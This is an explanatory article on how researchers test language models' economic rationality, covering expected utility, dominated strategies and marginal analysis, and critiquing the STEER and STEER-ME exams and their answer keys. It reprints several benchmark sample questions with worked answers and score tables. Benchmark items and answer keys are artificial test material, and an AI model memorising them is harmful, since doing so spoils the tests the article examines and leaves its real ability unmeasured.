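# Testing the economic rationality of language models with expected-utility questions, strategic games and profit tasks

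## Rational choice, games and profit: the ideas the tests use

Economic rationality means choosing the available option that best serves one's own preferences, given one's beliefs. Economists developed a precise theory of this in the twentieth century, and since about 2023 researchers have used it to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a model which of two gambles to take, have it bargain with another model, or give it a shop to run, and then compare its choices with those that would be rational under the theory.

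The definition is narrower than the everyday word "rational". Someone who prefers a quiet life to a large income is economically rational if she takes the quiet job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside whether a person's desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable.

The practical reason for the tests is that companies already let language models negotiate over money. Walmart uses software agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) from the company Pactum to agree small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). The tool FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) note in *STEER-ME*, a microeconomics exam, that models built for finance already advise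 investors. They argue that such models should first show a firm grasp of the fundamentals, as human advisers must.

A user who hands over such decisions needs some way to know when to trust the model. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, a broad exam on economic rationality, point out that a system built on a language model is much harder to validate than a program with hand-written rules, so occasional errors could do significant harm even if the system does better overall. An agent can also be very good at raising revenue but do so by breaking the law, so *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) treats economic capability and economic safety as separate properties.

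### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. When the outcome of every option is guaranteed, a rational agent picks the option with the highest utility. When outcomes depend on chance, economists use expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

A sample question in STEER describes a patient with a 40% chance of recovery under Treatment A. Recovery has a utility of 50 and failure to recover a utility of 15, so the expected utility of the treatment is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 15 = 29. A doctor who maximizes expected utility would choose Treatment A over a treatment with a certain utility of 25, but not over one with a certain utility of 35. The patient ends up with a utility of either 50 or 15, and the expected utility is an average used to compare treatments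 before the outcome is known.

In an exam question, the examiner makes up utilities such as the 50 and the 15. For a real agent, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that one could measure utilities by offering gambles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. We then offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok for her is 3/4.

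The end points were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and her choices would be the same. Only the relative distances between the numbers are meaningful, so we cannot directly compare one agent's utilities with another's.

### The four axioms and what they leave open

Nothing so far explains why a rational agent should care about a weighted sum. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied a reason in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences between options, including lotteries with known probabilities, and required those preferences to meet four conditions, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

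- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so when each of them becomes one prize in a lottery, at the same odds and with the same alternative prize.

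Independence is easier to see in an example. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, since the water is common to both. (In STEER the word has another meaning. There it is the demand that a third option on the menu should not change the agent's preference between the first two.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

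An agent that breaks an axiom can lose money. For example, an agent breaks transitivity if it finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it will be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It then has what it started with but less money, and a trader could repeat the same swaps.

So far the agent has been told the probabilities, but a shopkeeper ordering stock has to judge for herself how likely a busy week is. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He showed that if an agent's choices meet a longer list of conditions, they imply both a utility function and a set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs. A thorough test of rationality therefore has to examine a model's probabilities as well as its preferences.

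The axioms do not specify which utility function an agent should have. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, give the example of a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. A risk-neutral agent, which values a gamble at its average money payoff, takes the gamble because it pays $10 on average. A risk-averse agent might have a utility equal to the square root of the money it receives, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For this agent, the sure $5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it takes the $5. Both agents satisfy every axiom, so a test should not count either choice as a mistake.

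Anyone who wants to mark answers right or wrong must therefore add an assumption. In STEER, Raman and colleagues assume that utility rises in a straight line with money, which makes the risk-neutral option the correct one. They use this as an easily understood reference point and do not claim that it is right in every circumstance. The answer key, meaning the options that a test's designers count as correct, depends on this assumption, so a cautious model can lose marks without being irrational. A question can avoid the problem by stating the goal, such as by asking which of two jobs has the higher expected salary. Expected utility has critics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends.

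### Choosing when others are choosing too

Unlike a gamble, a competitor reacts to a person's choices, and economists model this kind of interaction as a game. A game specifies the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. STEER includes a game in which two companies each decide whether to spend on marketing. If its rival spends, a company earns 5 by spending and 0 by not spending. If its rival doesn't spend, it earns 10 by spending and 3 by not spending. Spending is therefore the best response in both cases.

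Holding back is then a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A rational player never chooses a dominated strategy, so testers can judge a model's choice without knowing what it believed about the other players.

Most games take more work. The game below comes from *Strictly Dominated Strategies & Iterative Removal*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

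| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row M | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Row D | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 1 |

At first no row dominates another. But C gives the column player more than R in every row, so a rational column player never picks R. With R removed, U gives the row player more than M in both remaining columns, so M is removed too. C then gives the column player more than L in both remaining rows, which removes L. Against C, the row player gets 4 from D and 2 from U, and so picks D. This procedure, repeated removal of dominated strategies, ends at D and C.

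Each step after the first requires a further assumption about how the other player thinks. The column player needs only to be rational to drop R. The row player drops M only if she knows that the column player is rational. The column player drops L only if he knows that she knows this, and the last step requires one more layer of knowledge. A model that can compare two numbers can still fail to follow this reasoning.

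D and C also form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The concept goes back to John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). A game can have several equilibria. For example, two drivers heading towards each other are safe when they pick the same side of the road, so both choosing left is an equilibrium and so is both choosing right. The definition does not determine which of the two they should choose.

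Equilibrium play is not always the most profitable. Suppose the row player in the table has good reason to think her opponent is confused and will pick R. Her best response is then M, which pays 5, while the equilibrium strategy D pays nothing. An economically rational player chooses the best response to her beliefs about the other players, and equilibrium is the special case in which everyone does this and everyone's beliefs are correct. Scoring models on whether they play the equilibrium can therefore rank them differently from scoring them on how much they earn against a particular opponent.

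### Profit and the next unit

A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs. To find the output with the highest profit, economists compare what selling one more unit would add to revenue (marginal revenue, or MR) with what making it would add to cost (marginal cost, or MC).

change in profit from one more unit = MR − MC

A firm should expand as long as one more unit adds more revenue than cost, so profit peaks where the two are equal. OpenStax's *8.2 How Perfectly Competitive Firms Make Output Decisions* gives the example of a farm that sells frozen raspberries at $4 a pack. Going from 60 packs to 70 adds $40 of revenue and $25 of cost, so profit rises from $75 to $90. The next ten packs add $40 to both, so profit stays at $90. Ten more would add $66 of cost for the same $40 of revenue, and profit would drop to $64.

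The farm is too small for its sales to affect the market price, so its marginal revenue equals that price. But many firms have to lower their price to sell more. Suppose a shop sells 10 lamps at $20 each and has to cut the price of every lamp to $19 to sell an eleventh. Its revenue rises from $200 to $209, so the eleventh lamp adds only $9. A shopkeeper who compares the lamp's cost with its $19 price will sell too many.

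By the same reasoning, a firm should hire another worker if the extra output would sell for more than the wage. It should also ignore costs it has to pay whatever it decides. OpenStax gives the example of a yoga studio that owes $10,000 in rent for the month whether or not it opens, and would pay teachers $15,000 if it did. With revenue of $20,000, the studio would lose $5,000 by opening and $10,000 by staying shut, so it should open.

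Rationality does not require maximising profit, because an agent may care more about something else. When a tester instructs a model to maximise profit, the tester gives it that preference, and the test measures how well the model's choices satisfy it.

### The kinds of test

The simplest format is the exam. For example, Raman and colleagues divide decision making into 64 "elements of rationality" and write multiple-choice questions for most of them. Exams test whether a model can pick the recommended option when the question supplies everything it needs, but not what it would do when the problem isn't laid out so clearly.

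Consistency checks do not require known correct answers. The researcher offers a model many related choices, or asks for many related probabilities, and looks for contradictions between the answers. With choices, the check can show whether a single set of preferences could explain them all, but not whether a user would want those preferences. Researchers sometimes summarize the result in a score such as the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

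In a played game, the model faces another model, a person or a program, and researchers can observe how it responds to the other side's moves. ContractSim, the simulation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), has two models negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English and then carry it out while chance events intervene. Such behaviour can be hard to interpret. A model that rejects a low but positive offer might be giving weight to fairness, or it might be imitating how people behave in its training text. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) acknowledges that it is still an open question of method what a model's behaviour in a game is evidence of.

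Some pricing, purchasing and bidding tasks have a best answer that researchers can compute in advance. In these tasks, they can measure a mistake by how much less money the model earned than it could have.

Finally, researchers put models in charge of a simulated or real business for weeks or months. Only this format lets them see whether a model keeps making sound decisions over a long period when each decision affects later ones, as in reordering stock and chasing suppliers. Usually nobody can calculate the best possible result, so researchers compare the model with a substitute such as a rule-based baseline (a simple hand-written policy that runs the same business). The result also depends on the agent harness (the prompts, tools and memory through which the model acts), and a poor harness can make a capable model perform badly.

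## The STEER exam on risk, bias and games

Raman and colleagues published STEER in February 2024, when the strongest model they could test was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores do not describe current models. The design still matters because later researchers have used the questions to test and train newer models, and because any exam with an answer key runs into similar problems. STEER is also unusually broad. Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote it, surveyed earlier decision-making benchmarks in *Rationality Report Cards*, a 2024 talk about the project, and counted only two to five tasks in each.

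### Building the exam

Raman and colleagues began with a syllabus. They divided decision making into four settings:

- Foundations: arithmetic, optimisation, probability, logic, and working out what someone else believes.
- Decisions by one agent: the axioms of utility, expected utility, and the avoidance of common human biases.
- Decisions among several agents: games of many kinds, including games that repeat without end.
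- Decisions on behalf of others: voting rules, and the design of rules for settings such as auctions.

Each of the 64 elements belongs to one of these settings and is a single ability that a test can measure, such as finding the best response to a known move. STEER focuses on elements where economic theory gives a definite answer. Where the theory allows several reasonable choices, as in a game with more than one equilibrium, the question states which behaviour is wanted.

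Some elements test whether a model avoids a well-known human mistake, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is the habit of continuing with a project because of the money already spent on it. In the sample question, a company has spent $500,000 on a project, the expected revenue has fallen to $700,000, and finishing would cost another $800,000. Like the yoga studio's rent, the $500,000 should not count. The company should stop, because finishing would cost more than the expected revenue.

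Raman and colleagues could not write enough questions by hand, so GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of them. For each element, they gave it a model question and a set of instructions, and asked for new stories in the same form with blanks in place of the numbers. In one of Leyton-Brown's examples, GPT-4 Turbo turned a question about two card games with entrance fees into one about two slot machines, and then into one about two carnival games. The team could then turn each story into many questions by filling the blanks with different numbers. They did this for 49 of the 64 elements and produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions.

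The templates differ in subject matter, which Raman and colleagues call the domain, and in difficulty, which they mark with a grade level of up to 13. A grade 3 question on expected utility has one uncertain option. Job P pays $82,500 a year, while Job Q pays $75,000 plus a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. Job Q's expected salary is $85,000, so it is the right answer for someone maximizing expected salary. In a grade 4 question, both options are uncertain. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500, while Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000. If one worsened patient cancels out one saved patient, X scores 0.35 × 1,500 − 0.65 × 500 = 200 and Y scores 0.

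A program threw out badly formatted questions, and two people then checked a random sample of about a tenth of the rest. They judged 98.54% valid. The lowest rate for any element was 97%, for the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one already owns it). These checks make it unlikely that garbled questions explain the low scores below. But the checkers judged whether each question was well formed and matched its element, not whether its answer key was right.

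The model that wrote the questions also came top of the exam, which may seem suspicious. Raman and colleagues later looked into this for their follow-up exam, STEER-ME, by replacing GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the question writer. They found no change in how models performed.

### Normalised accuracy

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. It is hard to compare across elements because random guessing scores 50% on average on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. Normalised accuracy corrects for this by rescaling the score so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

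normalised accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

A model that gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right is 45 percentage points above the guessing rate of 25%. A perfect model would be 75 points above it, so the normalised accuracy is 45/75 = 0.6, or 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

In the STEER paper, Raman and colleagues instead divide by the guessing rate, which in this example gives 45/25 = 1.8. But they also write that the measure always falls between −1 and 1. If that range is right, they cannot have used this formula, because a perfect score on four-option questions would be 3. The two formulas agree only when there are two options, because the guessing rate and the gap between it and a perfect score are then both one half. Raman and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between random guessing and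 perfect answers, which fits the formula above. The scores are therefore most likely shares of the gap, though this is an inference from their wording.

### Results from early 2024

The team tested 14 models, two from OpenAI and 12 with downloadable weights, on 134,750 questions. The published ranking covers 13 of them. These six show the range:

| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
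|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.61% | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.69% | 0.31 |
| Llama-2 70b | 41.73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 65b | 39.67% | 0.28 |
| Falcon 40b Instruct | 35.73% | 0.13 |
| Llama-2 7b | 9.06% | −0.43 |

Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could not reliably beat guessing. A score as low as 9% probably means that the smallest models often failed to name any of the options, since picking one at random would score much higher.

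GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Llama-2 70b by 20 percentage points on exact-match accuracy but by less than 0.02 on normalised accuracy. No single guessing rate can produce both gaps. Perhaps the two averages weight the questions differently. The ranking of the models is safer to rely on than the distance between any two of them.

The overall average also obscures a sharp drop in performance at higher grade levels. GPT-4 Turbo closed about three quarters of the gap on the foundations and about half of it at grades 3 and 4. From grade 9 onwards, where many questions use payoff matrices, it did about as well as random guessing.

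The weakest results were on best-response questions, which look easy because they state the opponent's move and the model only has to find its own highest payoff against it. GPT-4 Turbo scored −0.121 and GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.214, both worse than guessing. Yet GPT-4 Turbo did very well at grade 5 on dominant strategies, which are best responses to every move the opponent could make. Finding a dominant strategy requires some grasp of what a best response is, so the model probably had trouble reading the payoffs.

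Leyton-Brown gives an example that fits this explanation. In a card game described in words, a player is going to play an Ace, and the opponent would earn 14.34 by playing a Jack and 17.37 by playing a King. Asked for the opponent's best response, GPT-4 Turbo chose the Jack, explaining that it would earn 17.37. The model compared the right two numbers and picked the larger, but matched it to the wrong card.

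Some questions may also have made such mistakes more likely. In the sample question on repeated removal of dominated strategies, the model is the column player and its own payoff comes first in each cell, whereas most textbooks put the row player's payoff first. Under the question's convention, the column player should never choose Action L, but under the textbook convention it should never choose Action M. A model that used the textbook convention would therefore keep picking the same kind of wrong option, which could put its score below chance.

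GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.067 on repeated removal of dominated strategies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.073. Raman and colleagues mapped which abilities depend on which others. Repeated removal requires a model to read the matrix, work out what another player believes, find best responses and spot dominated strategies. Models usually did worse on an advanced element than on the simpler ones it depends on. Raman and colleagues single out Nash equilibrium as an exception, because they classed it as more advanced than repeated removal but models did better on it. They concluded that their Nash questions were at fault, because too few of them used games that need repeated removal. A decent score on the Nash element was therefore weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than it might seem.

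### Biases, and the effect of explaining first

On the bias elements, GPT-4 Turbo did better when outcomes were certain (0.575) than when they involved chance (0.377). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower on both but showed the same pattern (0.307 and 0.173).

One of the hardest elements concerned the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue a guaranteed payoff. The sample question offers two choices:

- Option A is a guaranteed $30, and Option B is an 80% chance of $45.
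- Option C is a 25% chance of $30, and Option D is a 20% chance of $45.

The chances in C and D are a quarter of those in A and B. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, someone who prefers A to B must have u(30) greater than 0.8 × u(45). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 makes 0.25 × u(30) greater than 0.2 × u(45), so the same person must prefer C to D. People who choose A and then D contradict themselves, whatever they think of risk. A cautious agent and a bold one can therefore both pass this element.

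GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.079 on avoiding the certainty effect when it answered directly, and 0.508 when Raman and colleagues asked for an explanation as well as an answer. On the reflection effect, where people play safe with gains and gamble with losses, asking for an explanation raised its score from 0.390 to 0.865.

Every model improved overall when asked to explain its answers, with the largest gains on the easier questions and the biases involving chance. Up to about three worked examples in the prompt also helped, but GPT-4 Turbo got worse with more. In early 2024 the gain from explaining depended on the wording of the prompt, whereas reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The low scores on the certainty effect, one of the biases involving chance, are therefore among the least likely to hold for newer models.

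Models sometimes named a bias and still gave the wrong answer. Leyton-Brown asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to finish a project that had already cost $700 million and would now bring in only $473 million. When finishing it would cost another $500 million, the model correctly advised abandoning it. He then lowered that cost to $400 million, so that finishing would leave the company $73 million better off than stopping. The model again advised abandoning the project, on the grounds that one should ignore sunk costs. An exam that included only cases where stopping is right would not have revealed this error.

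### Medicine and job offers

Raman and colleagues also compared each model's average score with its score in its worst domain. The gap was wide even for models with high averages, and it was widest on sunk costs, where GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the most bias in questions about investing in medical projects.

GPT-4 Turbo did worst at choosing the option with the highest expected utility when the options were medical treatments. Its answers became more erratic, but they did not lean consistently towards caution or risk. Raman and colleagues conjecture that the cause was the training that makes a model follow human preferences, which may have treated medicine as a sensitive subject.

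That is possible, but they offer it only as a conjecture, and Leyton-Brown's examples show that models also had trouble outside medicine. In his talk, GPT-4 Turbo chooses correctly between two slot machines but fails on two job offers. Job P paid $96,480. Job Q paid $88,973 plus a 95.24% chance of a $7,047 bonus. The model correctly calculated that Job Q was worth $95,684.56 on average, then wrongly recommended it as the higher-paying offer. Leyton-Brown reports that the model consistently struggled with job-market problems. Job offers are hardly a sensitive subject, so at least part of the variation between domains must have had another cause.

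The answer key does not seem to be the problem either, at least in the drug question described earlier. Drug X is expected to save more patients than Drug Y and to make fewer worse, so it is the better choice however much weight one gives to harm.

A model's good average on an element did not guarantee a good score when the same calculation appeared in a different story, so a hospital could not have relied on results from casino questions.

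### Testing the answer key

Some of STEER's questions are harder to defend. The sample question for the element "avoidance of risk-averse behavior" offers a choice between a guaranteed $10,000 and a 50% chance of $25,000. The gamble averages $12,500, so a risk-neutral agent would take it. But the model only has to say which investment it should choose, with no instruction to maximise expected money.

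An example shows when a cautious but rational agent loses marks. Suppose someone has wealth of 100 and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, a standard economic model of moderate caution. She can take a guaranteed 45 or an even chance of 100 or nothing.

- The guaranteed 45 brings her wealth to 145, with a utility of ln 145 ≈ 4.977.
- The gamble brings it to 200 or leaves it at 100, with an expected utility of ½ ln 200 + ½ ln 100 ≈ 4.952.

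She maximises her expected utility by taking the 45. The gamble averages 50, so her choice is wrong under an answer key that assumes risk neutrality. The gamble is worth a guaranteed 41.4 to her, because √(200 × 100) = 141.4. Whenever the guaranteed amount lies between 41.4 and 50, her best choice differs from the key's answer.

The choice also depends on wealth. With the same logarithmic utility, a person offered STEER's guaranteed $10,000 or its gamble would take the guaranteed money if she had less than $20,000 and the gamble if she had more. The question does not state the wealth of the model or the person it is advising, so expected utility theory alone does not determine the answer.

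The reflection effect raises a similar problem. In the sample question, a person chooses between a guaranteed gain of $50 and an even chance of gaining $100, and then between a guaranteed loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100. The options in each pair have the same average payoff, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Someone who takes the guaranteed gain but gambles on the loss has a utility function that curves one way for gains and the other way for losses. This pattern is common in people and violates none of the four axioms, so an agent that shows it has not contradicted itself as someone who chooses A and then D has.

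At least one illustration in the paper is wrong. It concerns ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "not red" than on "not black", because they know the odds for red. These choices are inconsistent, because the first makes sense only if you think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if you think there are more. The paper instead describes the inconsistent choices as red over black and "not black" over "not red". Someone who thinks there are 20 black balls would make exactly those choices, and would be right to. The example is from the appendix and may never have counted towards a score, but it shows how easily an error can get into an answer key.

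Raman and colleagues treat risk neutrality only as a reference point, and they let users decide how to grade a model and which elements to include in its report card. Someone who wants a cautious financial adviser can leave out the element on risk aversion, and a researcher who wants a model that imitates people can reward the human biases. This is a fair defence of the exam as a tool, but a weaker one of the headline averages, which include every element and use a single answer key.

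The effect on those averages is probably small. The module on risk-neutral expected utility contains five of the 64 elements, and one of those only requires the model to compute an expected utility. The worst results came from elsewhere. No attitude to risk justifies picking the smaller of two payoffs when the model knows the opponent's move, and Job Q was the wrong answer for anyone trying to maximise expected salary.

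### The limits that Raman and colleagues state

Raman and colleagues did not test any people, so there is no way to tell whether a normalised accuracy of 0.33 is better or worse than an ordinary adult's. The lack of a human comparison matters most for the bias elements, which exist because people tend to fail them.

The STEER paper describes its scores as lower bounds, since a better prompt might improve the same model's performance. The jump on the certainty effect shows how much a plain prompt could understate a model's ability. The paper also calls its grade levels somewhat arbitrary, so "chance from grade 9" reflects its ordering of topics, not a natural boundary in difficulty.

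The multiple-choice format has limits. STEER-ME, by the same group, found that models can sometimes work backwards from the listed options. Questions about completeness are awkward to mark, because any clear preference between two options satisfies that axiom. Consistency checks avoid this problem. A model that picks the right cell of a payoff matrix may still play badly against a live opponent.

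### Later evidence on reasoning models

No one seems to have rerun the full STEER exam on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 MS2Discovery (2025), a Canadian research institute, announced a talk by Leyton-Brown on an extended exam covering 124 elements and 28 models, but the announcement contains no scores.

The nearest thing is a partial rerun from mid-2025. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 50 questions from each of 48 STEER categories and asked them to reason before answering. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the raw share of correct answers for four of the models, which is not comparable with normalised accuracy.

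| Model | Foundations | One agent | Several agents | On behalf of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.6% | 75.1% | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.5% | 77.5% | 51.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 84.1% | 62.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.3% | 75.6% | 37.7% | 60.8% |

The most useful comparison is between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The reasoning model scored 11.6 points higher on games and slightly lower on one-agent decisions, which need less step-by-step work. On games, it did about as well as GPT-4o, a far larger model. The half-point difference between them is well within chance for about 600 questions.

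Repeated games remained difficult. One STEER element covers trigger strategies, which use the threat of punishment to keep two players cooperating. In the sample question, each player earns 4 per round if both cooperate. A player who cheats earns 6 once and then 3 in every later round, because the other player stops cooperating for good. Each round counts for 0.8 as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 and cheating is worth 6 + 0.8 × 3/(1 − 0.8) = 18, so the threat is enough to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o got 17.6% of the trigger questions right and the small reasoning model got 21.7%.

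Those figures are suspiciously low. The sample question is yes-or-no, and if the others are too, random guessing would get about half of them right. On the neighbouring element, which tests whether players can sustain a given payoff, GPT-4o got 82.4% and the small reasoning model 22.2%. Swings of this size suggest that the models consistently read the questions in a way that didn't match the answer key, or that they favoured one answer regardless of the numbers.

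Zhou and colleagues themselves call STEER's game questions "noisier", and two questions they print help show why. In a three-round negotiation, Alex's final choice doesn't affect the payoffs, so there is one less step to work through. In a question about two firms fixing prices, each firm earns more by keeping its price high whatever the other does, so neither is tempted to cheat and there is no puzzle about how to keep them honest. Both questions look as if a program filled a sensible story with random numbers.

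Zhou and colleagues put together 1,800 questions from the 15 categories that had proved hardest, after removing items they judged ambiguous or poor. About three quarters of the questions apparently came from STEER. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model released in March 2025, matched the answer key on only 868. Part of the shortfall must be real difficulty, since they chose the categories for being hard, but a capable reasoning model's answers differing from the key on about half the questions is reason to check the key as well as the model.

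They then trained the small reasoning model on the questions that QwQ-32B had answered correctly, and afterwards rewarded it for matching the answer key. Its score on 300 new questions of the same kind rose from 48.3% to 63.0%. Some of that gain probably reflects better economic reasoning, because the trained model also reached equilibrium more often in games it had not practised. The model may also have learned the answer key's conventions, since the training set included questions on attitudes to risk in auctions.

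Reasoning models seem to do better on tests outside STEER. OpenAI's o1-preview had the top score on every element tested in STEER-ME, a February 2025 microeconomics exam by Raman and colleagues, who also created STEER. In January 2026 Tak and colleagues found that models followed the axioms of rational choice more consistently when they could think before answering. The researchers judged the non-thinking models too inconsistent to include in their later experiments on preferences.

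## The STEER-ME exam on supply, demand and profit

STEER concentrates on gambles and games, so it leaves out much of an ordinary microeconomics course, including how a household divides its budget, how a firm chooses its output, and how a market arrives at a price. In February 2025 Raman and colleagues released a preprint of STEER-ME to fill this gap. Its questions involve almost no strategic play. Nearly all the people and firms in them take market prices as given, as a small farm does when choosing between wheat and corn, whereas a phone maker has to consider how its rivals will react to its price.

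The syllabus has 58 elements: 22 on consumers, 16 on firms, 10 on how individual choices add up to market prices, and 10 on how well a market or a policy serves society. Six further elements test the mathematics that the rest rely on, such as derivatives and systems of equations.

The team had written questions for only some of the 58 elements when they ran their tests (the preprint gives the number as 30, 35 and 37 in different places). They tested 27 models, 22 of them with downloadable weights. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku answered questions on 35 elements, the downloadable models on 20, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview on 13. Raman and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later in 2025, with the same counts of elements and models. The scores below come from the preprint and describe models released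 by late 2024. Most are normalised, so 0 again means random guessing and 1 a perfect score.

### Restyled templates and fresh numbers

Raman and colleagues again worked from templates with blanks for the numbers, but they added a restyling step. They asked GPT-4o to move each hand-written template into other subject areas, ten in all, and to rewrite it from up to five points of view, such as the first person or a third-person woman. One template asks for Sophie's consumer surplus when she buys textbooks at a given price, and another asks the same about John and his hockey sticks. (Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.)

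The team checked the restyled templates by hand, because GPT-4o sometimes changed the economics along with the story. They also had a model solve filled-in questions, which exposed mistakes in the wording or the numbers. GPT-4o then wrote many variants of each template with different objects and phrasing. A program filled each variant with 20 sets of random numbers and calculated the answers. It kept the numbers plausible, for example by making demand fall as the price rises. The team spot-checked 500 finished templates for each element and judged 99.88% valid.

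One purpose of this process is to limit contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well from memory. Anyone can regenerate STEER-ME with new stories and numbers, so memorising the old answers doesn't help a model.

A model could still have learned the templates. After practising on thousands of consumer-surplus questions, it would know which steps the next one needs, whatever the numbers are. Zhou and colleagues have already trained a small model this way on purpose, largely using questions from the earlier exam, STEER. They counted about 600,000 STEER questions by mid-2025. Raman and colleagues also offer their generator for training models as well as testing them. Their preprint describes it as a way to mitigate overfitting to benchmarks, while the later NeurIPS abstract makes the safer claim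 that it "could help to reduce" contamination.

### A wallet maker's investment

The preprint reproduces one profit question in full, with GPT-4o's answer. John's company makes leather wallets, and its output is 3.97K^0.45, where K is its capital. He has 3.3 units of capital and must decide how much to add for the next day. Tomorrow's price will be 2.7 with probability 0.24, 2.14 with probability 0.42, or 3.52 with probability 0.34. Adding capital costs the square of the amount added, and John values each unit of tomorrow's revenue at 0.37 today. The answer options are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09.

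The expected price comes first:

0.24 × 2.7 + 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.34 × 3.52 = 2.7436

John's expected profit is then the discounted revenue minus the cost of the new capital:

profit = 0.37 × 2.7436 × 3.97K^0.45 − (K − 3.3)² ≈ 4.03K^0.45 − (K − 3.3)²

As with the raspberries, he should expand until the next bit of capital adds as much to cost as to revenue. Calculus gives both amounts, and economists call the requirement that they be equal the first-order condition:

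1.814K^−0.55 = 2(K − 3.3)

At K = 3.74 both sides are about 0.88, so John should add 0.44, which is the first option. The question also gives today's price, 3.64, but this doesn't affect the decision because new capital cannot change today's sales.

Working out the profit at each option shows how much a mistake would cost him:

| Capital added | Expected profit | Loss compared with the best option |
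|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7.10 | none |
| 0.14 | 7.01 | 1.3% |
| 0.09 | 6.97 | 1.8% |
| 1.1 | 6.64 | 6.5% |

Each of the three wrong answers would cost John between 1% and 7% of his profit, but the exam scores them all the same. He would make 6.90 if he added nothing. Adding 0.14 would get him a little over half of the possible gain from investing, while adding 1.1 would leave him with less than 6.90.

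Small mistakes near the best answer lose little profit because revenue and cost rise at almost the same rate there. If John added 0.4 instead of 0.44, he would lose about 0.02% of his profit. But when Raman and colleagues asked questions without answer options, they accepted only answers within 2% of the key, so 0.4 would have counted as wrong. We therefore can't infer from low accuracy on such questions how much money a firm would lose by following the model's advice.

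### What happens without the options

GPT-4o chose the right investment for John by calculating the expected price and substituting each of the four options into the profit formula, instead of solving for the answer. It picked 0.44 as the most profitable without showing a number for any of the four profits. The team spot-checked correct answers to profit-maximisation questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them relied on trying the options.

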